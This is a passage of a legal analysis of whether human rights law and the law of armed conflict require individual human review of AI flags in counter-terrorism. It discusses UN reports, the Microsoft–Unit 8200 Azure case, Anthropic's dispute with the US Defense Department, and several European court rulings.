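The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), document A/HRC/59/53, applies the Principles to states and companies that buy AI from others. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, recommends that states "implement human oversight measures as safeguards when deploying AI systems". It separately recommends that they ensure independent oversight, so the first recommendation presumably refers to oversight by people inside the agency. Like OHCHR's wording in 2021, the first recommendation leaves open whether anyone must examine each flag. The Working Group adds that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight.

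The Working Group says that remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring are incompatible with human rights, and it wants governments to agree urgently on red lines. It does not define these terms. Screening all ten million of a country's air passengers might count as mass surveillance, and using a trained model to predict which of them are dangerous might count as predictive policing. In its formal recommendation to states, the Working Group drops the list and asks them to prohibit systems that "cannot comply" with human rights standards, which leaves each government to decide which systems those are.

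The Working Group is more cautious about security exemptions. It says that defence and intelligence bodies are deploying AI with "minimal, if any, transparency", and that the national security and defence exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention raise concerns about accountability, but it does not ask states to remove them. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, notes that the report takes no explicit position on these gaps, though he thinks it is a small step to conclude that legislation must be far more decisive. The high-risk sectors for which the Working Group recommends specific limits include law enforcement, migration, border control and conflict-affected areas, but not intelligence. A drafter can cite the report as evidence that exemptions are a problem, but it is weaker support for abolishing them.

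OHCHR's report on technology companies from the same session, A/HRC/59/32, covers firms that develop AI as well as those that use it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* says the report recommends that states require due diligence throughout a system's life and ensure effective remedies. The Centre's list of recommendations doesn't mention human review, prohibited uses or security exemptions. OHCHR's 2026 report is more useful on procurement. According to CADE's summary, public bodies often acquire AI through contracts under rules that may contain no binding human rights standards, and states should add contractual safeguards and oversight.

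### Whether due diligence implies individual review

Due diligence normally lets a company choose how to prevent harm, and Principles 17 to 21 do not specify human review as the method. A vendor could satisfy the Principles without an analyst if it could show that a second automatic check caught wrong matches as well as an analyst would.

On the better view, due diligence implies individual review only when an assessment finds that no other safeguard is adequate. The Working Group's recommendation of "human oversight measures" is unconditional, but the term is broad enough to include supervision of the system as a whole, so it does not necessarily require every system to have a reviewer. Under the Principles, due diligence also varies with the risk of severe harm and the context.

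For flags that lead to a stop, a search or an arrest, an honest assessment will usually find that an analyst needs to check each one before anyone acts on it. Nadia's border stop began with an outdated phone number. Making watch-list entries expire would remove many such numbers, and a monthly audit would find others, but neither would reliably catch the mistake in the hours between the match and her arrival at the border. An analyst who compares the name as well as the number can catch it in time. By contrast, software that sorts intercepted calls by language does little harm by itself, so checking a sample of its output might be enough.

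An assessment can also find that individual review would not be enough. The search for extremist accounts described earlier would produce about 130,000 flags, nearly all of them wrong. If the agency has only ten analysts, their review would not prevent the harm, and due diligence would favour using a better tool or not using one at all.

The agency or the vendor carries out the assessment, which weakens this conditional duty because both have reasons to conclude that a cheaper safeguard is enough. A statute could instead require individual review before any such action unless an independent body accepts another safeguard.

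### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. The reported system collected and analysed millions of calls a day, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited this type of use.

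On 25 September Microsoft told staff that it had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said the company had not looked at the ministry's data, because it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, and had instead used its own financial statements, internal documents and messages.

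The review is now closed. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, reports that the factual findings did not change after September. Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. It is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and reconsidering what should trigger extra due diligence. It has also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

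In the terms of Principle 19, Microsoft used its leverage and ended part of a relationship, which few technology companies have done with a military customer. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called the move "an important first step" and urged a comprehensive review of the company's dealings with the Israeli authorities. The organisation also said Microsoft had had ample reason to carry out heightened due diligence. Due diligence should start before a contract and continue throughout it, but a newspaper found the problem in this case.

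The withdrawal may have done little for the people whose calls the unit recorded, because Microsoft's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The Principles would have suppliers act together in such a case, but there is little sign of that. EFF, a US digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about similar concerns and received no substantive answer from either.

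Microsoft's responsibility also depends on whether it contributed to the harm or was only linked to it, because under Principle 15 a company should help remedy harm it contributed to. Access Now and the other signatories argue that Microsoft's services expose it to liability for complicity in atrocity crimes. Microsoft does not say in its summary which kind of involvement it accepts, and its five follow-up steps include nothing for the people in the recordings.

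Microsoft's terms require customers to implement human oversight and access controls when they use its AI. But the company acted on the ban on mass surveillance, and its published findings do not address whether anyone at the ministry reviewed the AI's output. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* criticised the review for never examining the data. Without access to the data, a supplier can tell from its bills that a customer is storing an enormous volume of recordings, but not whether an analyst listened to a call before someone acted on it. Checking compliance with a human oversight clause of this kind therefore requires an inspector with access to the customer's own records, and the supplier will rarely be able to fill that role.

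### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The company excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions.

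At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress designed with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. As a result, in April 2026 Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not to the Defense Department. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court decided whether the military should accept the two limits.

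The limit on autonomous weapons came close to writing a duty of individual review into a private contract, since it required a person to take part in the decision to attack. The limit on surveillance applied to the use of the system as a whole, so having a person review each flag would not have satisfied it. Anthropic raised both limits before any known harm under the contract, which is when Principle 17 says due diligence should start. The government's response is hard to reconcile with Principle 6, under which states should promote respect for human rights among their suppliers. A state can choose another supplier, but punishing one for its limits discourages other suppliers from setting their own.

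### Who should set the limits

The Defense Department argued that Congress and the military chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and that a vendor should have no say in lawful operations. It added that existing law and policy dealt with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, who could change the company's terms next month or interpret them in an unexpected way during an operation. An army with five suppliers might face five sets of rules. According to Microsoft's own summary, the company gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. Company staff were in effect judging parts of a rescue effort without supervision by any court or parliament.

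Suppliers reply that declining to sell something is different from making law. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith told employees, adding that every company decides which products to offer. Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so selling only for lawful uses is not enough to meet it. On surveillance, Anthropic answered more specifically that US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "All lawful purposes" offers little protection where the legislature has not yet dealt with a new technique, or has exempted security agencies from the law that would cover it.

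The government has the better argument about who should ultimately decide, but that argument supports limits set by the legislature, not by a defence ministry that asks suppliers to permit every lawful use. Until elected representatives set those limits, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available, and it is a weak one because agencies can switch suppliers. The Defense Department had another supplier the same day, and the Israeli ministry reportedly had another cloud service to move to. A statutory limit would bind the agency whichever company it bought from.

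### What would make the Principles binding

Legislatures can turn due diligence into a legal duty for companies. France did so in 2017, Germany in 2021 and the European Union in 2024. These laws were mainly a response to abuses in factories, farms and mines, so they focus on a company's suppliers. The French law covers the company, the firms it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers it has an established relationship with.

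The EU directive also covers business partners further down the chain, but only those that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It excludes these activities for weapons and other export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export. The duty does not cover what a customer does with the product. Amendments in 2026 restricted the directive to very large companies and postponed its application to July 2029.

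These statutes therefore largely exclude military customers such as the Israeli ministry, which was not Microsoft's supplier or distributor. Lawyers could argue that running a data centre in the Netherlands is part of Microsoft's own operations, which the EU directive covers, but that argument has not yet been tried. To bind suppliers of security AI, a law would have to expressly cover the end-use of products and services and state that customers include police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. An export licence should not replace the assessment, because licensing officials may never ask who will review the system's flags.

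Existing law can sometimes make businesses answerable for abuses connected with their operations or supply chains. According to Global Issues' *UN rights chief* (2025), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights pointed in November 2025 to recent rulings to this effect in Brazil, Colombia, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States. But such claims come only after the harm, and secrecy makes them hard to bring.

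The High Commissioner also repeated his support for a binding UN treaty on business and human rights. The Human Rights Council opened negotiations on one in 2014, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions, and they were still under way eleven years later. The draft would oblige states to require due diligence by law and to give victims access to courts. Unlike the Norms that failed before 2005, it would not place duties directly on companies. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, where Microsoft and Anthropic are based, voted against opening the talks.

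## What privacy, liberty and fair-trial law requires before acting on an AI flag

The ICCPR binds the state whose officers act on a flag, whoever supplied the software. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and Israel. China has signed it but not ratified it. The General Assembly adopted the text in 1966, and it doesn't mention computers or AI, so any requirement that a person check a flag must be inferred from general words such as "arbitrary". European courts have come much closer to stating such a requirement expressly, at least for airline passengers.

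### The ICCPR articles and the tests for restricting a right

| Article | What it guarantees | When it matters for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | No arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence | An agency collects and matches data, or an officer searches a phone |
| 9 | No arbitrary arrest or detention; reasons at the time of arrest; access to a court | An officer detains the person |
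| 14 | A fair hearing before an independent court; the presumption of innocence | A prosecutor uses the flag as evidence |
| 26 | Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | The system flags one ethnic group more than others |
| 2(3) | An effective remedy for a violation | The person complains or sues afterwards |

Article 14 of the ICCPR covers criminal charges and civil suits, so it does not help Nadia at the border, where nobody has charged her with anything. Article 12 is also relevant to travel bans because it protects the right to leave any country. A state may restrict that right only by law and where necessary for aims such as national security. The ICCPR gives foreigners no general right to enter a country, so a foreigner turned away because of a flag has a weaker claim than someone stopped from leaving.

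The United Nations fact sheet *Human Rights, Terrorism and Counter-Terrorism* (2025) explains when a state may restrict a right such as free expression. The restriction must be legal, meaning that a public law authorises it precisely enough for people to know how it applies to them, without giving officials unlimited discretion. It must be necessary for a legitimate aim, not merely convenient. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it suits the aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and the harm is not excessive. Articles 9 and 17 use the word "arbitrary" instead, but the Human Rights Committee has interpreted it to include reasonableness, necessity and proportionality, so much the same tests apply.

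In Nadia's case, a court would ask whether a published law allowed officers to stop people because of a watch-list match, whether the officers needed to do more than ask her two questions, and whether a shared phone number could justify searching or detaining her.

States can suspend some of these duties in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The suspension must be temporary, strictly necessary and limited to the area of the emergency. It could not justify a passenger-screening programme that runs every day for years.

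### The case for an implied duty of individual review

The argument from these articles to individual review has five steps.

1. Searching people, detaining them or stopping them from travelling interferes with rights that the ICCPR protects.
2. An arbitrary interference violates the ICCPR even if domestic law allows it.
3. A measure is arbitrary unless the state has reasons that fit the person concerned. According to the fact sheet, a state must be able to show why a restriction is needed "in a specific and individualized way". In General Comment 16 (1988), the Human Rights Committee adds that only the authority designated by law may decide to interfere with privacy, and that it must decide case by case.
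4. A statistical score gives no reason of this kind. It places a person in a group with similar data and estimates how likely members of that group are to be dangerous.
5. Someone must therefore look for a reason that fits the person before an officer acts.

The claim about scores is right for a trained model that rates travellers by their booking patterns. It is less convincing for a watch-list match, because a watch-list entry concerns a particular person and the question is whether the traveller is that person.

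The last step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that "someone" has to be human. Software could compare Nadia's name and date of birth with the suspect's and find the mismatch faster than an analyst. The fact sheet's phrase describes what a state must be able to show, which it might do in court months later. General Comment 16 gives better support, because deciding case by case sounds like an official's work. But the Committee wrote it long before agencies had such systems, and a government could reply that the designated authority decides when it sets the rules its software applies.

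The argument is stronger for arrests. Under article 9(2), when officers arrest someone, they must say why, and the Human Rights Committee expects the reasons to include facts about the alleged conduct as well as the legal basis for the arrest. An officer who knows only that a system produced a flag has no such facts to give, so somebody would have to read the file before the arrest.

The necessity test also supports individual review. If an analyst could have cleared Nadia in two minutes by comparing names, then detaining her without that check was harsher than necessary. This argument does not depend on any theory about statistics and reasons, but it applies only where a reviewer would probably have caught the mistake.

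### The case for a fair result by any means

The opposing view is that the ICCPR requires a fair result, and a remedy when the result is unfair, but lets each state choose its methods. The text gives this view some support. The drafters knew how to require a human decision-maker, and in Article 9(3) they required one, "a judge or other officer authorized by law", only after an arrest on a criminal charge. The remedy in Article 2(3) also concerns violations that have already happened.

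Supporters of this view can add that people make arbitrary decisions too. Officers stopped travellers because of their skin colour long before they had software. If a state could prove that a second automated check led to fewer wrongful stops than review by analysts, a rule requiring analysts would leave travellers worse off.

Secrecy prevents many people from obtaining a remedy, and even a traveller who wins in court three years later has still lost the days spent in detention. Relying on a later remedy is therefore reasonable for brief, reversible measures, such as extra questions at a desk, but poorly suited to detention.

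On balance, the ICCPR supports a duty of individual review before an officer detains someone because of a flag, and probably before an intrusive search or a travel ban. The case for requiring review is much weaker when an agency only watches a person more closely, though many intelligence flags lead to exactly that. A government could dispute these conclusions in good faith. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Rule of Law and Human Rights Aspects of Using AI for Counter-Terrorism*, which describes a project with Swiss and UN officials, notes "insufficient clarity" about how human rights law governs AI in this field.

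### The EU rulings on passenger data

EU law is clearer. In *Opinion 1/15 of the Court* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, examined a draft agreement under which airlines would send Canada the booking data of everyone flying there from the EU, and Canadian software would analyse it before the plane landed. The court found that automated analysis of unverified data always involves some margin of error, as the French government and the European Commission had conceded at the hearing. It concluded that any positive result must go through "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before officials act against the passenger.

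The judges based this duty on Article 15 of the draft agreement, which prohibited Canada from taking seriously adverse decisions "solely on the basis of automated processing". The opinion is therefore good authority for reading a ban on solely automated decisions to require individual review before action. It is weaker authority for finding the same duty in the ICCPR, which contains no such ban. However, the court required review because of the margin of error, and that reason applies to every system that flags people.

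The court also said the databases used for matching must be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada uses against terrorism and serious transnational crime. A rule like that would have applied to the outdated phone number in Nadia's case before any analyst saw it.

According to the opinion, Canada's border agency credited passenger data with helping it arrest 178 of 28 million travellers in a year, or about one in 157,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this as evidence that the screening served public security. It also allowed the transfer of every passenger's data, because the purpose was to find people the authorities did not already know about. It objected to other parts of the agreement, such as the transfer of sensitive data.

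The second case concerned the EU's own directive on passenger data. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It relied on European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, according to which individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches. At that rate, if Nadia's analysts received 270 flags a day, they would confirm at most 45. The Commission's figure measures how often reviewers overruled the software, so it does not include dangerous passengers whom both the software and the reviewers missed.

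The directive already required individual review, and the court spelled out what that involves:

- The analyst must check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the system produced a discriminatory result.
- The Passenger Information Unit must not pass the match on if the review leaves nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion.
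- States must give analysts clear rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for the review, so that analysts treat similar cases alike.
- The unit must keep records of the processing, including the individual review.
- The authority that receives the match must, where the two differ, prefer the result of the individual review to the result of the software.
- The person concerned must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authority need not disclose the criteria themselves at that stage.
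- A court must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program works. The person must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

The EU court's ruling is more specific than any UN text discussed so far. The reviewer must apply a standard of reasonable suspicion, and the unit must not pass on a match that fails it. Robinson and Suchanow's statement that there is no enforceable international law is therefore wrong for passenger data in the EU, though it is more plausible for other tools and regions.

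The court required independent supervision as well as individual review. If the police later ask for a passenger's stored data, a court or independent authority must normally approve the request. The Passenger Information Unit cannot approve it, because police officers may work there on secondment and the unit is too closely connected with the authorities that make the requests. The judges also said that the unit, its data protection officer and the national regulator need enough staff and equipment to do their checks, so an agency could not use its budget to excuse hasty reviews.

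### Why the court ruled out self-learning systems

Under the directive, a unit may compare bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review.

The judges added that such systems could make individual review pointless, because an analyst might be unable to discover why an opaque program had flagged a passenger and would have nothing to check. The passenger could also lose the right to an effective remedy, since it is hard to prove that a result was discriminatory without knowing what produced it. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, a commentary on the case, similarly warns that automated screening turns assumptions about personal characteristics and risk into code, and that its opacity weakens remedies.

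The ruling clearly excludes a system that rewrites its own criteria. A vendor might try to comply by training a model on past cases, having officials approve it, and freezing it until they approve a new version. The criteria would arguably be pre-determined, because nothing would change without human approval. But a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so an analyst might still have nothing to check. The safer reading is that a unit may use a frozen model only if its analysts can find out why it flagged a particular passenger.

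The court also ruled that a unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert, and that entries must rest on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. This could protect a journalist whom a state lists for her writing, if someone checks why each name is there.

### When a score counts as a decision

In a case about consumer credit, the EU court rejected a defence similar to one that agencies often make, that their software only advises and an officer decides. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose and correct its data. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

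Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision, because lenders relied on it so heavily that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency could avoid the rules by treating its score as mere preparation, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made.

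Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that this conclusion rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. The same test could apply to flags. If border officers searched 98 of every 100 travellers whom a system flagged, they would formally make each decision, but the flag would in practice determine whom they searched. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the flag would then be the decision. By contrast, analysts who reject five out of six matches, as those in the EU did, are plainly deciding for themselves.

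A high rate of agreement gives an inspector good reason to look closer, but it does not prove that reviewers are approving flags without thinking, because a very accurate system would produce the same rate. Under the US test described earlier, an agency could avoid a rule by adding a signature at the end of an automated process. A drafter could use the court's approach to prevent this.

The SCHUFA ruling does not apply directly to most counter-terrorism flags. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already explained in the Belgian case that a separate directive on police data, not the GDPR, governs the work of Passenger Information Units on terrorism and serious crime. That directive has its own restriction on solely automated decisions, so judges could extend the ruling's reasoning to it, but they have some freedom not to.

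Even under the GDPR, a statute can authorise an automated decision if it provides safeguards that include a right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. Like the "access to human review" discussed earlier, that right does not suit secret systems, because the person affected has to request it.

In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar procedure could work for a security agency that does not want to reveal its criteria to a suspect.

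### Bulk interception and the stages of a search

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, has ruled directly on the work of intelligence agencies. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. Its most important ruling for the analysis of communications came from a challenge to the UK's bulk interception programme, in which agencies collected very large numbers of messages and then searched them.

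In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning protection at each stage of the process. The court described four stages, in which the agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, applies selectors (search terms such as an email address), has analysts examine the results, and then keeps or uses the final product. The British government argued that meaningful interference could occur only when the agency selected a message for examination, but the court treated the intrusion as increasing from stage to stage.

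The judges found three basic failings. No independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors, and the agency could use selectors linked to an individual without prior internal approval. The court unanimously found that the programme violated Article 8. It assessed the system as a whole, so strong safeguards at one stage could partly make up for weaker ones elsewhere, but here they were not enough.

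The missing internal approval for selectors is the part of the ruling closest to individual review. That approval would come before the search, when someone decides to look for a particular person's messages. In Nadia's story, the equivalent is when the police ask to put a suspect's phone number on the watch-list. A supervisor who had to approve the request could ask how old the number was. But the ruling does not clearly require a second person to check the result before an officer acts on it.

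Reading a private conversation is itself a serious intrusion, unlike the checks in the passenger-data cases. An analyst who compares Nadia's name with a watch-list protects her with little intrusion on her privacy. But if a system wrongly flagged 129,870 people's accounts, as in the earlier example, an oversight rule requiring analysts to read all their messages would greatly increase surveillance. For intercepted communications, a drafter should therefore require the reviewer to examine the reason for the flag first, and to open the content only if that reason is sound.

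The court said it had to assess surveillance programmes with limited information about how they work, so it tests their safeguards. An agency with excellent written procedures might therefore pass even if its analysts ignored them. In a separate opinion, some judges called for clearer minimum safeguards and stricter scrutiny, and criticised the majority for giving too little weight to the first stage of interception.

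### Facial recognition when the match is correct

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin held a peaceful one-man demonstration on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure. Police found photographs and a video of it on Telegram and identified him in less than two days, although nothing in the material named him. Several days later they arrested him on the underground, allegedly using live facial recognition cameras. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of his protest.

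Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition software, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or show him any record. The Russian government did not deny his account. The judges concluded that the police had used the software and that this interfered with his private life. A state that keeps no records therefore cannot rely on the lack of evidence to defeat a claim, at least where the circumstances point strongly to facial recognition.

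In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. Russian law allowed the police to process biometric data for any offence, however minor, and Glukhin's protest had put nobody in danger. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It did not ban the technology, but the police need detailed rules and adequate safeguards against arbitrary use (Cocito, 2024).

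Individual review would not have protected Glukhin, because the software apparently found the right man. An officer who carefully compared the photographs would have confirmed the match, and Glukhin would still have been arrested. He needed a law that barred the use of facial recognition against peaceful protesters, or an independent judge who could refuse to authorise it. A binding rule on human oversight has to limit what agencies may search for as well as require them to check the results carefully.

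### Which states and agencies these rulings bind

| Source of law | States it binds | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Its parties, more than 170 states | Covered, subject to suspension in an emergency |
| EU Court of Justice | The 27 EU member states | Covered only where EU law applies; much national security work falls outside it |
| European Court of Human Rights | The 46 members of the Council of Europe, including the UK and Turkey | Covered |

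A Strasbourg judgment formally binds only the state that lost the case, but other members know that the court will probably apply the same reasoning to them. Russia left the Convention on 16 September 2022, and the court could decide Glukhin's case only because the events happened before that date. The ICCPR still applies to Russian police who use the same cameras today, but the court cannot hear complaints about that use.

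For intelligence agencies in EU states, the rules on passenger data partly depend on where the data came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that states may use data collected under the EU's passenger data directive only against terrorist offences and serious crime. Belgium therefore could not allow its intelligence services to use the data for general monitoring. The court also said that states may not keep the data in a single database that officials can search for other purposes. An agency that gathers its own data for national security may fall outside these rules, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to it.

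Outside Europe, much depends on domestic law. The United States joined the ICCPR with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. If US border officers detained Nadia because of a flag, she would need a claim under American law to sue them, even if she had a strong argument that article 9 implies a duty of review.

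## What the right to life and the law of armed conflict require for AI targeting

The safeguards that matter most for target nominations are those that apply before the attack, because a state can compensate a traveller it detained by mistake but cannot undo an air strike. Which safeguards apply depends on whether the state is fighting an armed conflict.

### Which law governs a counter-terrorism strike

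An armed conflict between states exists as soon as one of them uses armed force against another. A conflict between a state and an armed group exists only if the violence is intense enough and the group is organised enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out this test in the Tadić case in 1995, and occasional bombings do not usually meet it.

Governments have a reason to claim that they are in an armed conflict, because being in one widens the range of people they may lawfully kill. In October 2025, after US forces had begun attacking boats in the Caribbean, the US administration told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the attacks violated human rights law. More accurate software would not resolve this disagreement, because if Türk is right, correctly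 identifying a smuggler's boat does not make it lawful to kill the crew.

Outside armed conflict, article 6 of the ICCPR prohibits arbitrary killing, and states cannot suspend this prohibition even in an emergency. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee says officials may kill intentionally only when this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. They may not, for example, shoot an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody.

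Some governments have stretched the meaning of "imminent". In a paper leaked in 2013, the US Justice Department argued that a senior al-Qaeda leader could pose an imminent threat even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Months of phone records might justify a strike on that view, but they could not on the Committee's, because they show whom a person knows rather than what that person is about to do.

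During an armed conflict, three rules apply to every attack. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objects, but not civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to check their targets and limit the harm to civilians.

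Suppose software nominates a man because he phones three known commanders every week. What an officer has to judge depends on which law applies:

| Question | Outside armed conflict | In armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Is he a lawful target? | Only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone | Only if he is a fighter, or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting at the time |
| Must officers try to arrest him? | Yes, if they can do so without endangering lives | Usually not, though Israel's Supreme Court required it where feasible for civilians taking part in hostilities |
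| What about people nearby? | Officers must plan the operation to minimise the risk to everyone's life | The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive |
| What do the phone records show? | A reason to investigate | Possible membership, but he could also be a relative, a doctor or a journalist |

Outside armed conflict, then, police can at most use a target nomination to decide where to look, and someone on the spot still has to see the threat. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has a similar concern about autonomous weapons that target people. It warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that police might start using them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

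Having a person on the spot is not enough if that person has been misinformed. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, in Gibraltar. Officials had told the soldiers that the suspects had a car bomb they could detonate by remote control. None of the three was armed or carried a detonator, and their parked car contained no explosives. In McCann v. the United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the operation had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

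The same thing could happen with an AI system. An analyst sees a probability, a briefing officer reports it as fact, and the soldier exercises judgment but relies on a false premise. A rule on human oversight therefore has to cover the people who pass on the assessment as well as the soldier who fires.

### What attackers must check in war

The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must:

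- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm
- call off an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 50, if in doubt about a person's status, they must treat that person as a civilian. "Feasible" means what is practicable at the time, so an officer whose unit is under fire may check less than one planning a strike for the following night.

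The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. It also mainly covers wars between states, whereas most counter-terrorism campaigns are against armed groups. Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law, fills much of this gap. In a 2005 study, the ICRC found that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions are customary rules in both kinds of conflict. The United States criticised the study's methods, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

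Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded negotiators in March that this is already a legal obligation. But the defence ministry usually reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results.

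It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a target nomination system, because the system does not fire anything. The better view is that Article 36 applies when an army relies on the system's output to choose whom to attack, since the system is then part of the army's method of warfare. A review could measure how often the system nominates civilians, but retraining the model might make the result out of date. Article 36 does not specify when a change to a system requires a new review.

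In paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions about the right to life and about who is legally responsible. It says states should not develop or use them unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6 and other international law.

This puts the burden on the state that wants the weapon, but it does not ban the weapon or require a person to approve each target. Paragraph 64 is more useful for decision-support systems. In it, the Committee says that failing to take precautions in war also violates article 6, and that states should generally disclose how they identify targets.

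The United States and Israel deny that the ICCPR applies to what they do outside their own territory, but other states broadly share the Committee's view that human rights law remains relevant. The UN General Assembly affirmed in a non-binding resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that both human rights law and the law of armed conflict apply to these weapons.

### Whether software can make the judgement

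One argument against delegating these duties to software relies on the Protocol's wording. Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and the proportionality test compares the harm they expect with the advantage they anticipate. In the Galić case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. If software makes the decision, there may be no person whose expectations a court can examine, and nobody to punish for an unlawful attack.

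Those who think only the result matters reply that armies have for decades used weapons without approving each target. A ship's defences, for example, can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Software might also make fewer mistakes than people, as it might at the border. If so, the duty to minimise civilian harm might require an army to use it.

Precautions are duties of conduct, so a purely results-based view misstates the law. A commander who bombs a house without checking it breaches Article 57 even if everyone inside turns out to be a fighter. Civilian deaths do not necessarily mean a breach if the commander checked properly but was deceived by the enemy.

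But the argument from wording does not settle the debate. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences has also made a judgement, namely that anything approaching at a certain speed will be a missile. Governments on both sides accept that the law binds people and not machines, but they disagree about how far in advance, and how generally, a person may decide.

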